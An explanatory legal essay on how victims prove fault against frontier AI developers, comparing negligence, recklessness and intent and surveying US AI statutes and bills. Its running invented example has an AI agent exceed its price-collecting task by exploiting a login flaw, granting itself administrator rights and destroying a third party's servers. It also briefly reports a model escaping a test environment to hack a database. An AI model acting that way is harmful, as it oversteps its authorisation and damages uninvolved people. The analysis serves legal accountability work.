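# Proving Fault in Frontier AI Liability Law

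## What a fault element is and how a court decides it was proved

A fault element is the part of a liability rule that requires proof of carelessness or a state of mind, in addition to proof of harm. Most American accident law has one: a driver who hits a cyclist pays only if the driver was careless. Under the alternative, strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Legislators write fault elements into AI statutes that apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Judges also apply fault elements to these developers by default through negligence, a branch of tort law, which is the mostly judge-made law of compensation for wrongful injury. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers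 at present, because courts have not settled whether software counts as a "product".

### An invented case

Suppose a frontier developer, Halden, sells access to an AI agent, meaning a model that can operate a computer and carry out a task over many steps. A customer tells the agent to collect freight prices from the web. One of the sites belongs to Orrin, a shipping firm that has never dealt with Halden or the customer. The agent meets a login page, finds a flaw in the software behind it, gives itself administrator rights and overwrites the firmware on forty servers, damaging them beyond repair. Orrin loses $4 million in hardware and bookings. This scenario is plausible, since Ramakrishnan reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked another company's database on its own.

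To recover in negligence, Orrin must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Damage is easy to prove here because the servers are physical property. If the agent had only cost Orrin some sales, many courts would have dismissed the claim as pure economic loss (Choi 2024, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*). Duty should also be easy to prove, even though Orrin was a stranger to the developer. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung 2024), a developer owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it.

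### Breach, and who holds the evidence of it

Breach means that Halden did not take reasonable care, which is the precautions a reasonably careful firm would take in the same situation. The test is objective. Choi writes that a developer cannot defend itself by claiming ignorance of a commonly used technique, or by pointing to industry standards if the whole industry lags. But the law does not require it to have adopted cutting-edge research that few practitioners use yet.

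Orrin's own records will show the break-in, but not what Halden did in the year before. Orrin still needs information that only Halden has: whether Halden tested the agent against login barriers, what happened in the tests, who read the results, what a fix would have cost, and why the company released the agent when it did.

The facts Orrin wants arise at particular stages of building a model. Engineers first assemble training data and choose an architecture, then run an algorithm that adjusts a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Nobody writes the weights by hand, so Orrin will not find a line of code instructing the agent to break in. More of the relevant human choices come afterwards. Staff decide which behaviour further training will reward, and they might reward finished tasks without penalising trespass. They write the agent's standing instructions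 and choose the tools it may use. They run safety evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do. Then somebody decides whether and how to release it. Halden can monitor use and cut off a customer if it keeps the model on servers it controls, but it permanently gives up that control if it publishes the weights for download. Decisions like these tend to leave records in test results, launch reviews and staff messages.

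Breach depends on such decisions, so the opacity of neural networks matters less to it than one might expect. Ramakrishnan observes that courts judge car makers by their company policies, deliberate release decisions and the fatality rate of a product line, and that they decide whether a person was careless without evidence from neuroscience.

Ramakrishnan thinks that where a model has behaved egregiously, the victim will probably find enough evidence of breach to reach a jury. On this view, the main problem is the cost and uncertainty of the search, which shrink settlements and may deter some victims from suing at all. That seems right for an agent that breaks into a stranger's network, but less so for ambiguous behaviour. If the agent had merely sent so many price requests that Orrin's site crashed, the crash itself would be weak evidence that anyone at Halden had been careless.

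### Breach-to-harm causation

Ordinary causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the connection between them is not too remote or unforeseeable (proximate cause). If Orrin can trace the intrusion to Halden's model, it can show that the agent wrecked the servers. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some victims will never learn that an AI system was involved. Halden might reply that the agent was an independent actor whose choices broke the causal chain. Choi finds this unpersuasive because a developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible for it. California has barred the defence by statute.

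But Orrin has to do more than connect the agent to the servers. It must prove that the careless part of Halden's conduct, and not merely the product, caused the injury. Scholars call this "tortious-aspect causation"; breach-to-harm causation is a plainer name. Say the evidence reveals that Halden skipped a two-week test of how the agent behaves when a site refuses it entry. Orrin must now show:

1. that the test would have exposed the tendency to break in;
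2. that Halden would then have delayed the release or added a safeguard;
3. that the delay or safeguard would have prevented this particular attack.

All of these concern a world in which Halden acted differently, and nobody can observe that world. If each step is 75 percent likely, and the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.75³, or about 42 percent. Orrin could have the better of the argument on every step and still fall short of even odds on the whole. (Jurors seldom do this sum, and judges seldom invite them to.)

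Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI developers, has argued that this requirement will defeat many deserving claims, because nobody can trace the path from a missing test to a harmful output through an opaque model. Ramakrishnan answers that courts have often relaxed the requirement when it would shut out a whole class of plausible victims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about a drug overdose, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and such an accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain did not turn back for a sailor who had last been seen more than five hours before the crew noticed he was missing. The appeals court made the shipowner pay in full, even though a search might well have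 failed.

Under Calabresi's reasoning, Orrin would reach the jury because the skipped test was meant to prevent break-ins. The reply to Weil is therefore good, but it depends on strong evidence of breach. Judges are lenient about causation when they have that evidence, so Halden's internal records have to support both breach and causation. Orrin also cannot know when it files whether its judge will be lenient.

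### The ladder of fault

Negligence is the lowest level of fault. Some statutes, and most serious crimes, demand more.

| Level | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | A fact that would help prove it against Halden |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Failure to take reasonable care, whatever the defendant was thinking | Other developers run a cheap test for break-ins, and Halden ran none |
| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A report of break-ins in 3 of 200 test runs, and a manager's reply: "ship it" |
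| Knowledge | Awareness that a fact exists, or that a result is practically certain | Complaints that the agent is breaking into other firms' systems this week, and a decision to leave it running |
| Intent | A conscious aim to bring about the result | An order to use the agent to disable Orrin |

The definitions of the fault levels above negligence follow the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the Code's drafters wanted legislatures to drop words such as "maliciously" that have no fixed meaning. States have borrowed heavily from the Code, and the wording in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Definitions Intentional Knowing Reckless* (2025) is close to the original. Under the Code, proof of a higher level also satisfies a lower one, so a prosecutor who shows knowledge has also shown recklessness. Negligence is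 harder to prove under the Code than in a civil case, because the prosecutor must show that the defendant departed grossly from reasonable care, while Orrin need only show that Halden fell short of it.

Recklessness is the hardest level of fault to define. In *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, Rapp argues that courts have failed to interpret it consistently for two hundred years. In fraud and defamation it means something just short of knowing that a statement is false, while elsewhere in tort it fills a gap between negligence and intent, according to *Recklessness in Tort* (2024). Under the Model Penal Code, the defendant must have been aware of the risk. Under the second *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of judge-made law, the defendant need only have had reason to know the facts that would have alerted a reasonable person to a high degree of danger. If Halden's managers never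 opened the test report, they might be reckless under the Restatement's definition but not under the Code's. Justia's page on California's jury instruction, *CACI No. 3113. "Recklessness" Explained*, cites a case in which the court held that jurors could treat a care facility's pattern of knowingly understaffing to save money, in breach of regulations, as worse than simple negligence. Jurors could treat a developer the same way if it skipped required tests release after release to meet launch dates.

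Knowledge can be actual or constructive. Actual knowledge is the defendant's own awareness of the relevant fact. Constructive knowledge is attributed by law to a defendant that should have known the fact, so it is much closer to negligence than its name suggests. Even actual knowledge of a fact does not require certainty. Under the Code, awareness of a high probability is enough, unless the person really believes the opposite. Knowledge of a result is harder to assess. If the agent breaks into a stranger's system once in 100,000 tasks and customers run ten million tasks, Halden can expect about a hundred break-ins. It is practically certain that somebody will suffer one, but does not know that it will be Orrin. The third *Restatement of Torts* advises courts to treat such certainty as intent only when the harm is to a particular victim or a small local group, because otherwise every large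 manufacturer would count as intending its accidents.

### Standards of proof and the two burdens

A standard of proof sets how sure the judge or jury must be. Most civil claims, including Orrin's, require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning a likelihood above 50 percent. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher civil standard with no agreed percentage. In California it means that the fact is highly probable, and a plaintiff there must meet it to win punitive damages, which are added to punish malice, oppression or fraud. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The same evidence can therefore be enough in one proceeding but not in another. Suppose the only open question is whether the manager read the test report before release, and jurors think it 60 percent likely. They can find Halden reckless and award the $4 million, but they cannot add punitive damages,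 and a criminal jury with the same view would have to acquit.

Orrin normally carries two burdens on each element. The burden of production requires Orrin to offer enough evidence for the judge to let the jury decide the issue. The burden of persuasion requires Orrin to convince the jury, so Orrin loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Lawmakers and judges can change either burden, and Ramakrishnan would let a clear malfunction alone satisfy the burden of production on breach.

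### Where a claim can fail

Federal procedure gives Halden three main chances to defeat the claim, and state courts have broadly similar stages. Halden can first file a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and asks whether they amount to a plausible claim. Orrin will not yet have seen Halden's files, so it will have to rely on press reports, published safety documents and perhaps a former employee. Other plaintiffs have managed to allege fault at this stage. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of a teenager who died by suicide alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first major tort suit over a chatbot built on such a model, to proceed. A settlement was reported in January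 2026, so no jury decided whether the company had been careless.

Discovery is the pre-trial stage in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents, data and testimony, including answers from employees under oath. Pre-trial inquiry into the facts was narrow and cumbersome before the modern federal rules, according to a passage in CALI's *Exercise Seven*, a teaching text. EDRM's *Rule 26* says a party may now obtain any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Judges weigh proportionality partly by the amount in dispute and partly by the parties' relative access to the information. Relative access favours Orrin, but the $4 million in dispute may not justify a request for every training record. Orrin cannot obtain confidential legal advice or records that never existed, so if Halden ran no test, there will be no report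 to request.

Orrin will also need an expert witness, since few jurors know what a careful developer tests for or whether a given test would have caught the problem. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side offering an expert must first show the judge that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods, and applies them reliably. The current wording took effect in December 2023 after six years of committee work, which the committee's reporter recounts in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). The requirement of reliable methods may be the hardest to meet in AI cases. Choi notes that, according to the federal government's own framework for managing AI risk, there is no consensus on how to measure that risk.

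Halden's next chance is summary judgment. According to Justia's *Rule 56. Summary Judgment*, the judge must grant it if there is "no genuine dispute as to any material fact" and the law favours the party asking. Halden does not have to prove that it was careful. It can win by pointing out that Orrin has no admissible evidence of breach, or none that a breach caused the harm. However, a party that explains under oath why it cannot yet present essential facts may get more time for discovery, according to Florida Justice's *FRCP 56 Summary Judgment*.

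At trial the judge can still withdraw the case from the jury if no reasonable juror could find for Orrin. Otherwise jurors usually return a general verdict, a single finding for one side, without separate answers on breach and causation. Strong proof of carelessness can therefore make up for thin proof of causation without anyone outside the jury room knowing. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that most viable claims settle before this stage, but the settlement amount still depends on the claim's chances at each stage. If Orrin's lawyers put its chance of getting through all of them and winning at one in four, the $4 million claim is worth about $1 million before expert fees.

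Orrin also has weaker investigative powers than anyone else who might pursue Halden. It cannot compel evidence before it files suit, and often cannot do so until its complaint survives a motion to dismiss. A state attorney general enforcing a consumer-protection law can usually demand documents and sworn testimony before filing anything, and so can find out whether there is a case before pleading one. Under an AI statute, that power depends on what the legislature provided. Prosecutors can summon witnesses before a grand jury, search offices with a warrant and offer an engineer immunity in return for testimony. A corporation, unlike a person, cannot resist a subpoena by invoking the privilege against self-incrimination. But prosecutors must prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt, and grand jury secrecy keeps much of what they collect from private plaintiffs like Orrin.

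## Fault requirements in AI statutes and bills

Orrin's claim against Halden would proceed under judge-made negligence law. Legislatures can change what Orrin has to prove, and in autumn 2026 Congress was debating whether to do so. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Eastland also reports that few precedents settle how careful a developer has to be.

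Almost every measure that would make developers liable for ordinary carelessness is still a bill or a draft, or died before anyone enforced it. The enacted state laws cover narrower conduct, namely intentional wrongdoing in Texas and missing or false safety disclosures in California and New York. State attorneys general enforce these laws, so victims get no new claim. Any federal bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse and must be reintroduced.

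### Reasonable care

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, went furthest in spelling out what reasonable care means for a frontier developer. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place against "critical harms", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. The attorney general would have enforced the duty. To win the largest penalties, up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, the attorney general would have had to show that the violation had injured someone, damaged or taken property, or created an imminent threat to public safety.

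The bill listed four things for a court to weigh in deciding whether a developer had been careful:

- the quality of its written safety protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed that protocol;
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risks.

None of these was conclusive, but the attorney general could have used them to work out which documents to look for. Comparing a developer with others would have needed the other developers' records too, although the bill also required developers to publish redacted protocols. Documentation matters most for a case like Orrin's. In an ordinary negligence claim, the plaintiff can't request a report on a test that the developer skipped, but under SB 1047 thin documentation would itself have counted against the developer.

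The AI LEAD Act would give victims their own federal claim. Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced it with the Republican Josh Hawley in September 2025, and Congress has not passed it. It applies far beyond frontier models. Durbin and Hawley, in *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, define an AI system as any software that can make or facilitate predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions by algorithmic methods. Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), a claimant can win against a developer by proving any one of four things by a preponderance of the evidence, along with proximate cause:

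1. The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system.
2. It failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings.
3. It made an express promise about the system, and the system did not live up to it.
4. The system was in a defective condition and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

Under the last of these, strict liability, the developer pays even if it "exercised all possible care", and even if the victim had no dealings with it. Orrin may still have to look into what Halden's staff did, because the bill adds a requirement for design claims. The claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". It is unclear which claim this requirement covers, because it refers by number to the claim for careless design but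 uses wording ("unreasonably dangerous because of a defective design") that belongs to the strict claim. If a judge applied it to both, Orrin would need much the same evidence under either, such as a rival's agent that stops at login pages or an internal proposal to penalise trespass in training. A claimant need not prove an alternative design if the original was "manifestly unreasonable", but the bill does not define the phrase. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill was partly modelled on a template from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that drafts bills for state legislators.

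Another provision would help Orrin more, because a court could infer a defect without proof of exactly what was wrong. The incident would have to be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and other causes could not be solely responsible. An agent that breaks into a stranger's servers while collecting prices fits that description well. It is a poor fit if the agent only crashes the site by sending too many requests, since sites also crash when the software visiting them works as designed.

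To win a failure-to-warn claim, the claimant must prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it given the science of the time. A test report on Halden's own agent would prove that Halden knew, and published research on similar agents might prove that it should have known. A customer would have a stronger claim than Orrin, though, because under the bill, a warning's adequacy depends on what it tells the ordinary user.

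Orrin also might not be able to sue at all. The bill defines a "person" to include companies, and the heading of its main section refers to harm to a "business or consumer". Yet the section creating the right to sue lists only the U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Read literally, that excludes a shipping firm. The compensation the bill provides for is also "on behalf of individuals". A judge might decide that Congress could not have meant to exclude companies, but Halden's lawyers would raise the issue in a motion to dismiss.

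Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, has similar liability provisions. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), developers would face claims in negligence, strict liability and warranty, and claimants would again not have to prove an alternative design if the developer's design was "manifestly unreasonable". The draft expressly covers financial harm, so it might allow a claim for the lost sales that many courts would dismiss as pure economic loss. It also sets a separate penalty of at least $1 million a day for advanced developers that do not take part in mandatory federal evaluations. That violation would be easy to prove, because the agency running the evaluations would have records of who took part.

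A third federal proposal was still under negotiation in September 2026 and had no published text. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Reuters. Companies would have to design their products "with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks". If a statute kept that wording, the duty would be easier to satisfy than a duty to take reasonable precautions, because a developer could point to its safety framework, the written policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks, as proof of the goal. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. Nobody would have to prove in such a challenge that a breach caused harm, because no harm would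 have happened yet. The parties would argue over a prediction of harm, and safety evaluations would probably be the main evidence on both sides.

Colorado enacted a duty of reasonable care for a different danger, algorithmic discrimination. Its AI Act of 2024 required developers of "high-risk" systems, meaning those that help decide matters such as hiring, lending and housing, to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination. A developer that had followed the Act's rules on documentation and disclosure would have been presumed to have used reasonable care unless the attorney general, who alone could enforce the Act, rebutted that presumption. Other states have considered related protection for companies that follow recognised risk-management practices, such as the federal government's AI risk framework, according to MultiState's *Who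 Pays When AI Causes Harm*.

No court had to apply Colorado's standard. The legislature postponed the Act to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. The new law replaces the general duty of care with more specific duties. Developers must supply technical documentation, and companies that use automated systems for important decisions must tell people so and explain decisions that go against them. These duties are narrower but easier to enforce. An attorney general can prove that a notice is missing by producing the customer's file, whereas proving that a developer took too little care over discrimination would have required bias tests, experts, and agreement on how much testing is enough.

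### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires intent, the highest level of fault. It prohibits anyone from developing or deploying an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims" to incite or encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. It also prohibits systems built with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the act, a disparate impact (a worse outcome for one group) does not by itself prove that intent.

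Halden would face little risk of liability under this law, because its agent encouraged nobody to do anything and nobody at Halden wanted a break-in. Even a case against the developer of a chatbot that had talked several users into self-harm would be difficult. The attorney general would have to show that the developer aimed at that result, and few companies write such an aim down. Showing that the developer knew the result was practically certain across millions of conversations would probably not be enough, since knowledge is a lower level of fault.

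The attorney general has two tools that Orrin lacks. Before suing, the office can demand information about a system's purpose, training data, known limitations and monitoring, and it must give the developer written notice and 60 days to cure a violation. A right to cure usually benefits developers, but here the notice might also help the state. If a company reads a description of what its system is doing and leaves the system unchanged for those 60 days, the state can more easily argue that the company wanted the result. That is still an inference, and the company could answer that it disagreed with the notice or was working on a fix.

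Illinois SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported, would have used a fault standard to protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms, meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer would have been immune if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety protocol and transparency reports. A developer that had merely been careless would still have lost its immunity if it had failed to publish them.

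For a developer that did publish, the bill would have changed the test from negligence to recklessness, but only for the largest disasters. If a carelessly released model seriously injured 99 people, each could have sued in negligence, but if it injured 101, each would have needed evidence that somebody at the company consciously disregarded the risk, such as the manager's "ship it" in reply to a report of break-ins. Orrin's $4 million loss would have been too small to trigger the shield, so Orrin would have faced an easier legal test than the victims of a catastrophe. SB 3444 did not become law. The RISE Act, now before the U.S. Senate, contains a narrower shield for AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work. It would leave room for state-law claims of fraud and knowing misrepresentation.

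Hacking by AI agents raises the opposite difficulty, because existing law already requires intent and legislators want to lower the requirement. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or who knowingly send code or commands and thereby intentionally cause damage. Victims can sue under the Act, but it expressly excludes claims for the negligent design of software. Orrin could prove that the agent did almost everything the statute describes and still have no defendant with the required state of mind. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reported Weil's warning that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, yet nobody would be liable.

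Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced their AI Agent Accountability Act at the start of October 2026. The day before, Hawley had called for new rules at a Senate hearing, which put him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the bill would make both the operators and the developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills.

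That is much closer to negligence than to intent. Orrin would no longer need to prove a guilty mind at Halden, but would need to establish which limits were reasonable, for instance by showing whether developers generally train agents to stop at a login page or block commands that overwrite firmware. Halden's evaluations of the agent's hacking ability would be the natural place to start. If the criminal penalties depended on the same word, a prosecutor would have to prove unreasonableness beyond a reasonable doubt although experts disagree on how to measure the risk, and I doubt many would try.

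### Disclosure and truthfulness

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. The law contains no general duty to take reasonable care. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and can seek up to $1 million per violation. Employees can sue if the company punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger.

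The duty to comply with the framework has no express fault requirement. Suppose Halden promises in its framework to run a two-week intrusion test before every release, then skips one. The attorney general can prove the violation with the published framework and the internal test calendar, without showing that a careful company would have run the test or that the test would have saved Orrin's servers. The weakness is that Halden writes its own framework. If it promises only "appropriate testing", a violation is much harder to prove because the parties must again argue about what was reasonable.

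SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. It exempts statements "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions, so the state can win without proving that anyone lied, by proving that the statement was false and that the developer carelessly failed to check it. Suppose Halden announces that it has completed all the tests in its framework, when its testing team has finished only half of them. The executive who approved the announcement believed it but had not asked the team. The executive acted in good faith but probably not reasonably, in which case Halden would be liable.

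The statute does not specify who must prove good faith. Courts commonly require the party relying on an exception to prove that it applies, which here would be the developer. The developer would then have to disclose who checked the statement and what information they had, and some of that evidence may be legal advice it would prefer to keep confidential.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from *knowingly* making false statements about their safety documents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's SB 53. It drops the ban on unreasonably risky deployment and replaces "knowingly" with a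 good-faith exception like California's. The attorney general therefore cannot bring a claim under the Act for dangerous deployment, but false statements are easier to prove because the office no longer has to show what somebody at the company knew. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and victims cannot sue under the Act.

The Illinois legislature passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026. IAPP's *A view from DC* treats it as a response to the California and New York laws and identifies independent third-party audits as its main distinguishing feature. An audit could help a good deal with proof, because the auditor may already have documented a gap between a developer's promises and its practice that the attorney general would have to find in California.

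None of this compensates Orrin. The harm to its servers is also far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A published framework might still help Orrin's negligence case by showing which precautions Halden thought worth taking.

### California's bar on the autonomy defence

AB 316 is the one recent California statute that would directly affect Orrin's lawsuit. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from asserting as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

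The statute removes one of the defendant's arguments, but Orrin still carries both burdens on every element of negligence. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill gives the example of a pedestrian who sues the maker of an AI navigation system that "decided" to accelerate. The claim succeeds if the pedestrian shows flaws in design or testing. The legislature barred the defence before courts had tested it, and the analysis acknowledges that defendants in AI cases had mostly relied on other arguments, such as free speech, federal immunity for online platforms, and the plaintiff's failure to prove the elements of the claim.

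AB 316 also lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, which may let part of the autonomy argument back in. Halden cannot tell the jury that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent overwriting firmware to get freight prices. It would support that argument with the same facts: the behaviour was rare, no one had trained for it, and no test had shown it. Judges will have to decide how to separate the two arguments. Their decision should depend on what Halden could have anticipated when it released the agent, which again makes its test results central.

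Courts outside California could reach a similar position without a statute. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan et al., 2026) endorses a Stanford white paper which argues that autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility. Choi's view of the defence leads to the same conclusion.

### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October 2026. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their agents cause. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they took reasonable care.

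The change would be large for Orrin, which is a third party in this sense. Orrin would still have to connect the intrusion to Halden's agent and prove its losses, but it would not have to prove that Halden skipped a test or show how a skipped test led to the damage. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, supports a strict-liability model bill on similar grounds, arguing that victims "can't prove what they can't see".

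The remaining arguments would be about who was responsible for the agent. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task may all have contributed, and open models make the allocation harder still. In Orrin's case the connection is direct, because Halden ran the model on its own servers and sold access itself. If the customer had downloaded the weights and retrained them, Orrin might need almost as much technical evidence to identify the right defendant as proving fault would have required.

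### The texts compared

The table's last column is a judgement about which document would most help prove the disputed element. Statuses are as of early December 2026, except where a row gives an earlier date.

| Text | Status | Fault words or trigger | Who can sue | Most useful document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 | Failure to take reasonable care against critical harms | Attorney general | Safety protocol, read beside records of what staff did |
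| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, not passed | Lack of reasonable care; knew or should have foreseen (warnings); strict liability for defects | U.S. and state attorneys general, individuals, classes of individuals | Design review that rejected a safer alternative |
| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Negligence, strict liability, breach of warranty | Claimants who suffer harm; federal authorities for penalties | Design review; for missed evaluations, the agency's own file |
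| Senate duty-of-care proposal | In negotiation, with no public text, September 2026 | Design with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | Not settled; government could block releases | Safety evaluations from before release |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Legislature replaced it, May 2026 | Lack of reasonable care against known or foreseeable discrimination | Attorney general | Bias-test results |
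| Colorado SB 26-189 | Takes effect January 2027 | Missing documentation, notice or explanation | Attorney general | The affected person's file |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | In force since January 2026 | "Intentionally aims"; intent to discriminate | Attorney general | Design brief or instructions that state the aim |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Did not become law | Shield lost through intent, recklessness or failure to publish | Victims, under existing law | Internal warning and a manager's reply |
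| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Senate bill, not passed | Failure to put reasonable limits on hacking skills | Prosecutors and civil claimants | Evaluations of hacking ability |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Breach of disclosure duties or own framework; false statement, unless in good faith and reasonable | Attorney general; employees over retaliation | Published framework, read beside the test calendar |
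| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | Much as in SB 53 | Attorney general | Published statement and the record of who checked it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Legislature passed it, 2026 | Breach of transparency and audit duties | State authorities | Independent auditor's report |
| California AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | None; removes the autonomy defence | Creates no new claim | None; the plaintiff still needs proof of fault |
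| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | None; liability despite reasonable care | Third parties whom an agent harms | Logs that connect the agent to the harm |

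## Economic theory: how hard-to-prove fault changes a developer's incentives

Halden decides how much to spend on safety long before Orrin or anyone else can sue, and it has less reason to spend if it expects most victims to lose in court. Economists work out how much less with a simple method that goes back to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), which reprints a 1968 essay. Becker assumes that people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do, and that they discount a punishment by the chance of escaping it. To somebody indifferent to risk, a 5 percent chance of a $2,000 fine is as bad as a $100 fine that is sure to be imposed. Liability can be treated the same way, with Halden's expected cost equal to the damages multiplied by the chance of having to pay them.

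### Care when courts make no mistakes

Suppose Halden's next agent could break into hundreds of companies at once and do $1 billion of damage. (The figures in this example are invented.) The chance of this is 5 percent, and Halden could cut it to 1 percent by spending $20 million on intrusion tests and access controls. Expected harm, which is the loss multiplied by its probability, would fall from $50 million to $10 million. The precaution is worth its cost because it prevents $40 million of expected harm for $20 million.

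Under strict liability, Halden would buy the precaution because it lowers the company's expected costs from $50 million to $30 million. The $30 million includes $20 million for care and $10 million in expected damages for the disasters that still happen. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes this sum as x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. The injurer's expected costs equal the total cost to society, so the same amount of care minimises both.

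Negligence has the same effect if courts require exactly this precaution and can tell whether Halden took it. Halden then pays $20 million and no damages if it takes the precaution, and expects to pay $50 million if it doesn't. Taking the precaution therefore saves Halden $30 million, compared with $20 million under strict liability.

However, courts need much more information to apply negligence. Shavell points out that a court applying strict liability only has to observe the harm, while a court applying negligence must also determine how much care was appropriate and observe how much the injurer took. If a court cannot observe some part of a person's care, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, it cannot include it in the legal standard, and the driver has no legal reason to check often enough. At Halden, a court might be unable to observe how closely engineers read the transcripts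 of a test that the company's files list as complete.

### The decision to release

The two rules would differ even if courts made no mistakes. Under negligence, if Halden takes due care, it pays $20 million for safety and the victims bear the remaining $10 million of expected harm. If the agent would earn $25 million before safety costs, Halden makes $5 million by releasing it, although the release costs society $30 million. Under strict liability, Halden would expect to lose $5 million and would not release the agent. Shavell proved the general result in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Negligence controls how carefully people do something but not how much they do it, so even a careful driver takes too many trips.

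Weil relies on a version of this argument. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil holds that courts ask only whether a developer failed to take a reasonable precaution, so the victim loses if the model's dangerous behaviour emerged in ways that current science cannot predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by calling its model's behaviour unpredictable. The developers had all argued that they took reasonable precautions.

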